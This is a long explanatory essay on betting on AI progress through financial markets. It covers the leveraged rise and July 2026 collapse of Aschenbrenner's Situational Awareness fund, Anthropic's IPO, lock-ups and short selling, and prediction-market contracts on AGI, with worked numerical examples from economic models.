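Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name as the essay. He raised $225 million from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payment company Stripe, and from two other technology investors (Son 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). By October 2025 the fund managed $1.5 billion (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). The American holdings it discloses to the regulator grew from a little over $200 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later, according to a Chinese newspaper report (证券时报 2026, *大跌67%！“AI股神”道歉，基金资产急剧缩水*).

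The fund also shorted software companies, including Salesforce and Intuit. The Free Press explains that Aschenbrenner expected AI models to destroy much of the software business. Owning chipmakers and shorting software companies makes money if AI replaces software, and the short positions offer some protection if all technology shares fall together. But if investors begin to doubt that spending on AI will pay off, chip shares may fall while software shares recover, and the fund would lose on both.

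### The puts in the spring filing

In May 2026 the fund disclosed what it had owned on 31 March, and much of it looked like a bet against AI. Puts made up 61.9% of the $13.7 billion total, according to a blogger's line-by-line review of the filing (kiankyars, 2026). The largest puts covered $2.04 billion of shares in a semiconductor fund, $1.57 billion of Nvidia and $1.07 billion of Oracle. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* called the puts an $8.5 billion bet against AI chips.

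But $8.5 billion is the value of the shares that the puts covered, as in the reports of Burry's Palantir bet, and the fund paid far less for the puts. It spent about $85 million if they cost 1% of the shares' value, as Burry's did, and $2.2 billion if they cost 26%, like the three-year put priced earlier. The filing also excludes options that the fund had sold to others, under rules that the American securities regulator explains in SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026).

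The filing does not show why the fund held the puts either. They may have protected its shares in CoreWeave and other data-centre companies against a general fall. Some may have been part of trades whose other parts, such as options the fund sold, do not appear in the filing. The fund held both puts and calls on the chipmakers Micron and TSMC, which is an unusual way to bet that their shares will fall. kiankyars warned against reading the puts as a simple bet on lower prices. According to the newsletter Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, the fund still believed in its thesis but had hedged it more.

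By 30 June the fund had made a large bet on memory chips. It owned 2.5 million shares in Sandisk and 4.8 million in Micron, which made up 28.0% and 27.5% of its disclosed holdings, according to HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*. In March it had owned 1.1 million Sandisk shares and almost no Micron shares, apart from options. Both share prices more than tripled between the two dates, so the fund was buying as they rose. The public learned about this only in mid-August, after the bet had failed.

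### July 2026

Shares in chip and data-centre companies fell steeply in July as investors worried that spending on AI infrastructure was not paying off. Between 30 June and 29 July, Sandisk fell 55%, Micron 36% and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy 46%, while the S&P 500 fell only 2% (Richmond, 2026, *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet*). On 30 July, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reported that the fund Situational Awareness had also lost money on its short positions in software companies such as Adobe.

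The banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise it, which lowered their prices further. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of what came next. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell more. By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was also trying to sell stakes in private companies, including $3.5 billion of shares in the AI company Anthropic, but that deal fell apart. He negotiated past midnight with Citadel and Millennium, two large hedge fund firms.

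Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares for more than 10% below their market value. The sale came to about $16 billion (张, *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*), so the discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. Citadel took only the shares that the fund had financed with borrowed money (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*). Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders and told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year, and that it would not borrow again.

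In November, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reported that, after fees, the fund lost 65% in the third quarter and gained 88.5% for the year through September. These figures imply that it was up about 440% for the year at the end of June. An investor who joined in January had almost doubled their money by the end of September. One who joined at the end of June had lost almost two-thirds of it and needed a gain of 186% to recover. AI shares fell again in October.

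Press reports differ on how big the fund was and how much it had borrowed.

| Report | Size of the fund | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Faber, 30 July | $24 billion | not given |
| Zuckerman and colleagues, 30 July | "well over $20 billion" | not given |
| Son, 31 July | $45 billion at its peak in July, about $10 billion after the sale | up to 400% |
| Roytburg, 31 July | $45 billion, then $10 billion | three to four dollars borrowed for each dollar of capital |

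A fund that loses 67% and has $10 billion left started with about $30 billion, if no investors joined or left, so the $45 billion probably includes some borrowed money. The leverage figures also can't apply to the whole fund, because its six largest disclosed holdings fell by more than 40% on average, weighted by size, and leverage of four times would have wiped it out. A loss of 67% suggests the fund's investments were worth around one and a half times its own capital. About a third of its holdings were stakes in private companies, and it may have borrowed mainly against the rest.

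### Rivals who sell first

Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen modelled this kind of episode in *Predatory Trading* (2005). When a large trader has to sell, other large traders who know about it can profit by selling first and buying back later, even if they think the shares are already too cheap. In the model, long-term investors buy whatever the large traders sell, but only at ever lower prices.

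Suppose a share trades at $100, and every million shares sold to long-term investors lower the price by $1. A fund in trouble has to sell 20 million shares. If no one else trades, the price falls to $80 and the fund receives $1.8 billion. But suppose a rival first sells 10 million shares, which lowers the price to $90. The fund's sale then lowers it to $70 and raises only $1.6 billion. The rival buys back its 10 million shares as the price recovers to $80. It sold at an average of $95 and bought at an average of $75, so it made $200 million, the same amount its selling cost the fund.

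Rivals can also cause the margin call themselves. If the fund has leverage of four times and its lender requires a 15% stake, selling 12 million shares is enough. Brunnermeier and Pedersen showed that such a crisis can spread to other traders, because the falling price hurts anyone who owns the same shares.

Some of what happened in July fits this theory. Shares in the fund's portfolio rose on Thursday after news of the sale, and *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributes the rise to the removal of a forced seller. The losses also spread to the trading firm Jane Street, which lost about $15 billion in July, partly through its stake in the fund and partly through bets on Asian shares, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

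But prices would also recover after a forced sale in which no rival had taken part. The evidence that traders targeted the fund comes mostly from unnamed sources and from Aschenbrenner, who had reason to blame someone else. Rivals could not have learned about the fund's Micron shares from its May filing, so they must have found out some other way. *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* (bitfinance) mentions reports that hedge funds shared what they knew. The SEC has since subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*), but this doesn't mean that anyone broke the law.

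The fund's selling can also explain only a small part of the 36% drop, even if it had further exposure through contracts with banks. It held 4.8 million of Micron's about 1.1 billion shares, less than half a percent. Forced and predatory selling probably made the month's losses worse, especially for smaller companies.

Investors with cash at such a moment can make large gains. Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% in July, its best month since 2022, according to International Business Times' *Citadel Bought Assets From Collapsed Situational Awareness At a Discount* (2026). In Shleifer and Vishny's model, client withdrawals force a fund to sell at the worst time. Most of Aschenbrenner's clients could not withdraw, as bitfinance points out, but his lenders could still demand repayment.

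### How lenders affect the price

In *The Leverage Cycle* (2010), the economist John Geanakoplos explains why prices can fall further in a crash than the news that starts it would justify. In his main example, a share will be worth $20 if two pieces of bad news arrive in a row, and $100 otherwise. Investors disagree about how likely bad news is. They can borrow against a share only as much as it is certain to be worth at the next date.

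At first, lenders will lend $69 against each $95 share, so a buyer needs only $26 of their own money. The most optimistic 13% of investors buy all the shares. When the first piece of bad news arrives, the price falls to $69 and these owners lose everything. Lenders now offer only $20 a share, because a share would be worth no more than that after further bad news. The next buyers are less optimistic and have to put up $49 a share, so leverage falls from 3.6 times to 1.4.

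The price has dropped by $26, although no investor's estimate of the share's value has dropped by more than $20. The rest of the drop occurred because the keenest buyers lost their money and the remaining buyers can borrow less. If AI shares work similarly, their prices depend partly on how much optimists can borrow. A high price may reflect a small group of enthusiasts who can borrow a lot, and a crash may remove them from the market without changing anyone's mind about AI.

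### Was the belief wrong, or the bet too large?

Aschenbrenner may have been right about AI but unable to wait. Jerry Diao, who runs a coaching firm for Wall Street traders, told Son that Aschenbrenner's views may be "correct in the long run" but that investors in public markets must prepare for the short term. Micron and Sandisk were reporting excellent business. Richmond notes that Micron had a record gross margin of 84.9% and that Sandisk's customers had committed to at least $93.9 billion of purchases. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to spring 2026 and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

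However, good forecasts about computing do not show that Sandisk was worth $2,274 a share at the end of June, 3.6 times its price three months earlier. The shares could be too expensive even if the demand for memory chips was real, so Aschenbrenner's fund needed to be right about both the demand and the share price.

The case that the bet was too large does not depend on what the shares were worth. The Free Press quotes a joke that one should "never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for the size of a bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For shares, the fraction of one's money to invest is approximately

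f = e / σ²

where e is the expected yearly return above the interest rate and σ is the volatility. Suppose an optimist expects AI shares to beat the interest rate by 40% a year, which is a very bold forecast, and their volatility is 80%. Then f is 0.4/0.64, or about 63%, so this optimist should keep over a third of their money in cash. To justify investing one and a half times their capital, they would have to expect 96% a year, and for four times, 256%. Someone who invests more than twice the Kelly amount can expect to do worse in the long run than by holding cash, even if their forecast is correct.

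It also matters when a trader borrows. A trader who put $100 of their own money and $300 of borrowed money into Sandisk at the end of March, and then borrowed no more, would have had about $1,130 net of the loan at the end of June and $340 on 29 July. A trader who borrowed more as the price rose, to get back to four times leverage at the end of June, would have lost everything. Someone who bought in March without borrowing was still 60% ahead after the crash.

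The size of the bet therefore explains the fund's collapse better than its lenders' impatience does. With a smaller position in the same shares and no loans, the fund would have survived July, and Aschenbrenner could have waited to find out whether he was right about AI. By September the fund was buying options linked to the chipmaker AMD, Bloom Energy and CoreWeave, according to International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026). Those options may expire worthless, but they cannot lead to a margin call.

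## Are there shares that track AI progress closely?

Aschenbrenner expected rapid progress in AI, but much of his money was in makers of memory chips, whose share prices also depend on factory capacity, inventories and the price of ordinary computers. An investor with a view on AI would rather own a *pure play*, a company whose value depends almost wholly on one thing. For most of the AI boom the public could not buy one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic listed in New York in November and is now the closest to a pure play among the leading labs, although only about a tenth of its shares could be traded in its first weeks.

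### Owning a lab through a bigger company

Suppose a fraction w of a company's value is a stake in an AI lab. If the stake changes in value by g and the rest of the company by h, the company's shares change by

w × g + (1 − w) × h

If a company's shares trade at $100 and its stake in an AI company accounts for $10 of that, a doubling of the stake raises the shares to $110, provided nothing else changes. An investor who correctly predicted the doubling earns 10%, and a fall of about 11% in the value of the rest of the business would cancel that gain. If the rest of the business returns 8% a year on average with a volatility of 25%, the shares have more than a one-in-five chance of ending the year lower even though the stake has doubled.

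The investor could hedge by shorting $90 of similar companies that own no lab. This ties up about $100 to get $10 of exposure to AI, and it works only if those companies closely match the non-AI part of the investor's holding.

Actual stakes in AI companies often make up less than 10% of the owner's value. OpenAI made up only about 3% of Microsoft's value in October 2025. A 15% stake in Anthropic at its listing price would have been worth about $167 billion, or 4% of the value of a $4 trillion company. These stakes have a much larger effect on reported profits. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune finding that roughly half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from raising the book value of their Anthropic shares. An investor who sees those profits rise may overestimate how well the companies' own AI businesses are doing.

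Progress in AI can hurt the companies that supply it. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares lost 17% after the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that it could train a strong model cheaply, because investors feared that labs would need fewer chips. Suppliers' shares can also move for reasons unrelated to what AI models can do, as Nvidia's did when they rose 31% in November 2026, when Jensen Huang returned.

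### Ways into a private lab

Before an AI lab goes public, its shares are sold mostly in *tender offers*, where the company lets employees sell to chosen investors at a set price. A 2026 tender offer valued Anthropic at $350 billion, and employees preferred to keep their shares, according to Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO*. Anthropic was worth more than three times as much when it went public that November, partly because it had raised a lot of new money.

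Large blocks of shares also sometimes come up for sale. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic to institutions for a reported $884 million, according to Augment. Ordinary investors could not bid for the stake, whose price valued the company at about $11 billion, a hundredth of its value at listing.

Wealthy individuals often invest in an AI lab through a *special-purpose vehicle*, a company set up to hold one investment. The buyer owns part of the vehicle, which owns the lab's shares or sometimes only a part of another vehicle. Suppose a vehicle takes 5% of the investment at the start and 20% of the profit. If the lab's shares triple in price, $100 becomes about $248 instead of $300. The vehicle also may not validly own what it claims to own. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would not recognise transfers of its shares made without its consent.

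Small investors could buy listed funds that own private shares. *Anthropic's Paid Users Reportedly Doubled Ahead Of IPO* (Malik, 2026) describes individual investors buying the KraneShares AI fund, the ARK Venture Fund and Fundrise's Innovation Fund in March 2026 to invest indirectly in Anthropic. ARK's fund had about 3.8% of its money in the company, so if Anthropic's value had doubled, the fund's assets would have risen by less than 4%.

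Some of these are closed-end funds, so they can trade far above the value of their assets. Destiny Tech100, which owned shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, listed in March 2024. Its price briefly passed $100 that April, roughly twenty times its last reported assets of about $5 a share.

An investor who is right about AI can still lose heavily by buying a fund at a large premium to the value of its assets. Suppose a fund has assets of $10 a share, a fifth of them in one lab, and trades at $30. If the lab doubles in value, the assets rise to $12 a share. The share price rises 20% to $36 if the percentage premium stays the same, but falls 60% to $12 if the premium disappears. The assets would have to triple in value for a buyer at $30 to break even without the premium.

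Such premiums last because traders cannot buy the shares a fund owns while the companies are private. Otherwise, they could short the fund and buy those shares, though shorting can be expensive. Now that Anthropic is listed, traders can do this for part of these funds' assets, which should shrink premiums based on Anthropic.

Private shares are even harder to bet against, because no broker has them to lend and the company can block transfers. Some cryptocurrency exchanges offered a substitute, contracts on Anthropic's value that involved no Anthropic shares. The contracts never expire, so the exchange keeps their price close to the reference value by making the side in higher demand pay the other a regular fee. Some optimists paid 1% an hour, or 8,700% a year, according to Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic*. That is $240 a day on a $1,000 position. Pessimists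 received these fees, but the exchange capped the total size of the contracts, so the trade could not have had much effect on the price of real shares.

### What lab employees may do

Employees know the most about an AI lab's progress, but while the lab is private, they can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale.

After a listing, insiders face a lock-up. The standard wording published by the law firm Cooley bars them for 180 days from selling, pledging or lending their shares, trading options on them, or entering any swap or hedge that passes the economic risk to someone else. A pessimistic employee therefore cannot buy puts instead of selling. The ban on lending also prevents outsiders from borrowing most of the company's shares to sell short.

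Anthropic's terms were looser at the start. Current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell some shares on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) puts the limit at 10% of the group's locked-up securities, or about 315 million shares. The group therefore held more than 3 billion shares, options and similar securities, worth up to $260 billion at the offer price. Employees who had become pessimistic about the company still had to keep most of what they owned.

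Some trading restrictions do not expire. American law forbids directors, officers and large shareholders to sell their own company's shares short, and forbids anyone at the company to trade on important information that isn't public. The ban on insider trading can also cover other companies' shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a manager at a drug company, liable for insider trading because he bought options on a rival after learning that his own employer was about to be taken over. An AI lab employee who knows about an unreleased model and buys Nvidia shares could face a similar case.

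### Anthropic's first week on the market

Anthropic set its share price at $83 on 18 November 2026, after demand pushed it above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, with a few existing shareholders contributing only 2% of them. The company sold another $26 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the public offering for individual investors.

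Anthropic now has about 13.4 billion issued shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The public offering of 1.127 billion shares was therefore about 8.4% of the company.

Anthropic's value depends on which shares are counted. At $83 each, the issued shares were worth $1.11 trillion. Lock-ups covered 15.5 billion shares, including those Anthropic may have to issue for stock options, employee awards and convertible notes. Adding the public offering brings the total to about 16.6 billion shares, worth about $1.4 trillion, which is closer to the $1.5 trillion in many headlines. The offering was less than 7% of this total.

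| Time | Share price | Value of issued shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.11 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | about $97 | $1.30 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion |
| Midday, 24 November | about $76 | $1.02 trillion |

An optimist who bought at the first trade had lost almost a third of their money by the fourth trading day. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI shares on the second day and news that Apple was planning its own AI agent. *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the price came within 5 cents of the offer price that day. It fell below the offer price on 24 November, for no clear reason.

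The banks that ran the offering may have had less reason to support the price by then. Banks usually sell about 15% more shares than the basic offering, which leaves them short. They close that position by buying shares in the market if the price drops below the offer price, or from the company at the offer price if it stays above. Anthropic's banks had bought all 147 million extra shares from the company by 20 November, so that source of demand was gone before the price fell below $83.

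The fall did not show that private investors had overpaid. In May 2026 they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the money they had just invested. Private valuations normally count options and similar claims, and counting those gives 16.6 billion shares. At $76 each, these were worth about $1.26 trillion, or $1.14 trillion without the new cash from the listing. But only about a tenth of the issued shares could trade in that first week, so the market price may also have reflected mainly optimists' views.

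### Betting against Anthropic and SpaceX

Pessimists could trade against Anthropic almost at once. By 22 November, *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (Leverage Shares by Themes, 2026) explained short sales, put options and two new inverse funds on the company, ANDD and ANSS. *The "Jensen Effect"* (FitzGerald, 2026) reported that traders were lining up to bet against Anthropic, and that on 24 November a Bloomberg analyst of such funds called what he saw in one of them a first for any single-stock fund.

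Traders also exchanged almost 300,000 puts and 200,000 calls by noon on 24 November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). One trader spent $7.5 million, or $6.85 a share, on puts that gave the right to sell at $75 until mid-December. The shares were at $77 and had to fall another 11% by expiry for the trade to make money. Higher put volume does not always mean more pessimists, because some of the largest trades that day were sales of puts with a strike price of $120, and their sellers would profit if the shares ended above $80.

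Betting against Anthropic was possible but expensive. Option prices implied a volatility of 96% a year. At that volatility, a one-year put on a $100 share costs about $34, twice as much as at a volatility of 50%. The share would have to fall by more than a third for the buyer to profit at expiry. An inverse fund, which returns the opposite of the share's daily move, would lose about 60% over a year in which volatility stayed at 96% and the share ended where it began.

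Short sellers avoid that cost but need to find shares to borrow. Short interest in Anthropic rose as the first large lock-up release approached, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. American brokers report short interest only twice a month, and the figures take more than a week to be published, so the first official count to include Anthropic, for the end of November, is due in the second week of December. Lending data are available sooner but are less precise.

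Borrowing a popular AI company's shares can be expensive when few of them are tradable, as happened with CoreWeave. In mid-2025, while insiders were still barred from selling, short sellers had sold 32% of the tradable shares and paid more than 150% a year to borrow them, according to AllMind's *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain*. The price had risen 287% since the listing in March, and short sellers had lost $1.6 billion on paper. By October 2026 short interest was still almost 24%, but the borrowing fee was 0.47%. Since many investors were still betting against the company, the fee most likely fell because many more shares had become available to borrow.

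The fee to borrow Anthropic's shares is unlikely to climb as high, because its float is much larger. At $80 a share, the public offering is worth $90 billion, and many of the shares belong to large institutions that lend them out. Short sellers would have to sell about $29 billion of shares to reach 32% of the offering.

SpaceX is the closest comparison by size. It bought the AI lab xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and listed its shares later that year. At those values xAI was a fifth of the combined company. If xAI doubled in value, SpaceX's shares would rise by 20%, and a failed rocket could easily cancel that gain. SpaceX is therefore a poor way to bet on AI progress in either direction.

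SpaceX is better evidence of whether pessimists can short a very large, newly listed company. Short sellers had sold nearly 29% of its float, or about $17 billion of shares, judging by the size of their gains. But SpaceX's price rose after its listing and took 21 trading days to fall below the offer price, while Anthropic's took four, according to Inquisitr. Neither company's existing shareholders sold much in the offering. SpaceX's sold nothing, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

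### What the end of the lock-ups should show

Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong explain in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006) why prices might depend on how many shares are free to trade. Like Miller, they assume that investors disagree and cannot sell short. They also assume that investors dislike risk, so each group will hold more shares only at a lower price.

Suppose group A thinks a share is worth $120 and group B thinks it is worth $80. Each group wants a million shares for every dollar the price is below its own estimate.

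| Shares free to trade | Price without short selling | Price with short selling | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $110 | $95 | $15 |
| 20 million | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| 30 million | $90 | $85 | $5 |
| 40 million | $80 | $80 | none |

With 10 million shares, group A buys them all at $110 and group B's opinion doesn't affect the price. With more than 40 million, the price has to fall below $80 for investors to hold all the shares. Group B then buys too, so allowing short selling wouldn't change the price. When short selling is free, the price also falls as the number of shares rises, because investors are taking on more risk, but it falls only half as fast as when only group A buys.

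In Hong and his colleagues' model, investors also pay for the chance to resell to someone more optimistic, as in Harrison and Kreps's argument. This chance is worth less when the float is larger, because the next group of optimists has to be much more optimistic to buy all the shares. The model therefore predicts smaller bubbles, less trading relative to the float and smaller price swings as lock-ups end.

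It also predicts that prices will fall when a lock-up ends, even though everybody knows the date. Until then, the most optimistic investors hold the tradable shares, and they trust their own judgement too much. They expect well-informed insiders to agree with them and keep their shares, so the price falls when the insiders sell more than expected. If buyers allowed for the extra shares in advance, the price would fall when the company published the timetable.

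Anthropic's timetable provides a series of tests. MarketWatch gives the maximum number of shares that can become free to trade on each date, and the totals are the sums of those figures.

| Date | Newly free to trade, at most | Total free to trade | Part of issued shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, public offering | 1,127 million | 1.13 billion | 8.4% |
| 19 November, employees and others | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 10.8% |
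| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13.0% |
| 5 January | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15.3% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 17.9% |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 20.6% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1,700 million | 4.45 billion | 33% |

More shares are released after each later set of results, over about a year. The four releases between 15 December and 2 February total 1.3 billion shares, more than the public offering, and would be worth $105 billion at $80 a share. According to EconoTimes, the venture investor Jack Selby warned before the listing that such releases could contribute to a wider market fall.

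If the theory is right, Anthropic's shares should do worse than other AI shares around these dates, and the gap should be larger when insiders sell a lot. The proportion of freely tradable shares that changes hands each day should fall from its very high level on the first day, when 857 million shares, or about 60%, changed hands. Borrowing shares should become cheaper if many pessimists had trouble finding shares to borrow.

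The price test will be hard to interpret for one company. At a volatility of 96% a year, a typical day's move is about 6%, as large as the fall that Schultz found before internet companies' lock-ups ended. An effect of that size could easily be missed even in an average over four releases. The largest release will also come just after Anthropic publishes its results, so any fall may be a response to them. Researchers will need many AI listings and will have to check how many shares insiders sold, because a release adds nothing to the supply if the insiders keep their shares.

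Evidence from earlier listings fits the theory. *As Lockups Expire, Tech Stocks Tumble* found that the end of lock-ups had pushed down the share prices of several technology companies that listed in 2019 and were already doing badly. CoreWeave's shares lost about a third of their value over two days in August 2025, just before its insiders could sell, though the company had also published disappointing results.

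### How well does a lab's share track AI?

A share in Anthropic is much closer to a bet on AI than a share in Microsoft is, but its value also depends on how Anthropic does against its competitors. At listing, Anthropic's issued shares were worth $1.11 trillion. OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose AI progresses so quickly that the two companies' combined value doubles, but Anthropic's part of the total drops from 57% to 25%. Anthropic's shares would then lose about 12% of their value, even though optimists had been right about AI progress.

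Shareholders also have limited control over what the company does with its success. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on other matters. This arrangement may benefit investors if it prevents a disaster or a scandal, but it could also lead Anthropic to delay a profitable model, in which case faster AI progress would not raise its profits.

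Unlike Nvidia, which already earns large profits, Anthropic is valued mostly on profits that are far in the future. It had $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's share price is therefore very sensitive to the discount rate and to what investors think the company will earn in the 2030s. On 23 November, Anthropic's shares slipped to about $86 while Nvidia's jumped by 31%, so the shares of two companies at the centre of the AI boom can move very differently on the same day.

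Owning shares in several labs would remove much of the risk of picking the wrong one. Stan reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though Fortune had reported in June that demand for OpenAI's own private shares had fallen. Until OpenAI lists, the public can buy into it mainly through owners such as Microsoft and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% in Tokyo on the day after Anthropic's listing. Even after OpenAI lists, Google's and Meta's labs would still be parts of much larger advertising businesses.

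## Can prediction markets carry long-range views about AI?

Prediction markets price AI questions well when the answer will arrive within months, but badly when it is years away. The share prices of AI labs reflect views about competitors, interest rates and management as well as AI. An *event contract* avoids most of this mixing by paying a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. CFTC (2026), a notice from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, classes such contracts as derivatives, typically with two possible payoffs.

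If Yes costs 20 cents, No costs about 80, because holding one of each always pays $1. A sceptic can buy No as easily as a believer can buy Yes. Neither needs to borrow a share, and both pay the full price at the start, so they never face a margin call.

### The AI contracts on offer

The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a cryptocurrency network. Their regular AI contracts are bets on which model will top the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Monthly trading in these contracts on Polymarket peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026, when Kalshi's total was $97,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Traders on all prediction markets exchanged $19.46 billion in one week of September 2026, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction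 Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Some contracts have longer horizons. In January 2024, Kalshi registered one on whether OpenAI will claim to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person (CFTC, *Designated Contract Market Products*, 2024). Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows that contract's prices in spring 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* covers Polymarket's version. Pessimists about AI valuations also had a contract, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports its price.

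| Event | Exchange | Price of Yes (2026) | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google has the top Arena model in November | Polymarket | 97 cents, 24 November | 30 November 2026 |
| The AI bubble bursts | Polymarket | 6 cents, October | 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | 12 cents, June | 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | 26 cents, April | 31 December 2027 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | 44 cents, April | 31 December 2029 |

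Most of the money is in short-term contracts. In December 2025, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. By June 2026, traders had exchanged only $78,000 on Polymarket's AGI contract for 2026.

### Nine years for ten cents

Suppose a contract on some AI event by 2035 trades at 20 cents, and a sceptic thinks it is worth 10. The sceptic buys No for 80 cents, waits nine years, and can expect 90 cents on average. The yearly return is

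(0.90/0.80)^(1/9) − 1 = 1.3%

American government bonds paid a little over 4% a year in 2024 and 2025. At 4%, 80 cents grows to $1.14 in nine years, without the contract's one-in-ten chance of losing everything. Even a sceptic certain that the event would not happen would earn only 2.5% a year from the contract.

Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar payment for some long-dated contracts in 2025. If the exchange pays 4% on the 80 cents, the sceptic's expected return rises to 5.0% a year, one percentage point more than the bond. If it pays 3%, the expected return is 4.05%, so the sceptic can expect almost nothing extra for the risk.

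| Years until the contract settles | Sceptic's yearly return, no interest | With 4% interest | Lowest price at which selling can beat a 4% bond, no interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 16.5% | 4 cents |
| 3 | 4.0% | 7.7% | 11 cents |
| 9 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 30 cents |

The last column applies even to someone who is sure the event will not happen. If the market pays no interest, a nine-year contract on an impossible event could cost 29 cents, and no patient sceptic would have a reason to sell it. The price can be lower only if some sellers ignore the interest they give up or expect to close their positions early. The effect is the same as that of Miller's missing pessimists, although the cause here is lost interest rather than difficulty borrowing.

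Believers tie up less money, only 20 cents per contract when Yes trades at 20 cents. They still need to think the event has a chance of at least 28% to beat the bond over nine years. Unless the exchange paid interest, anyone who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 between 35% and 51% would have had no reason to trade Kalshi's contract on it at 44 cents in April 2026.

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen tested this in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), using a large set of past transactions. Prices were reasonably accurate for events in the near future. For events further away, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Traders could profit from the error only by accepting a low return on their money.

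An extreme case is a Kalshi contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first. In Hugging Face's *kalshi scraper*, a copy of the exchange's listings from April 2026, a Yes contract trades at 11 cents and a No contract costs 90. A sceptic who bought No and waited thirty years to collect the dollar would earn about 0.35% a year, so the price contains almost no information about whether Musk will reach Mars.

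### Is the price the average belief?

Journalists usually report a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. Charles Manski questioned this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), even for contracts that settle at once. He assumed that traders do not mind risk, have equal amounts of money on average whatever they believe, and stake all of it. Let F be the fraction of traders who think the event is likelier than the price p. Each dollar buys them 1/p Yes contracts, and each dollar on the other side buys 1/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so

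F/p = (1 − F)/(1 − p), which gives F = p

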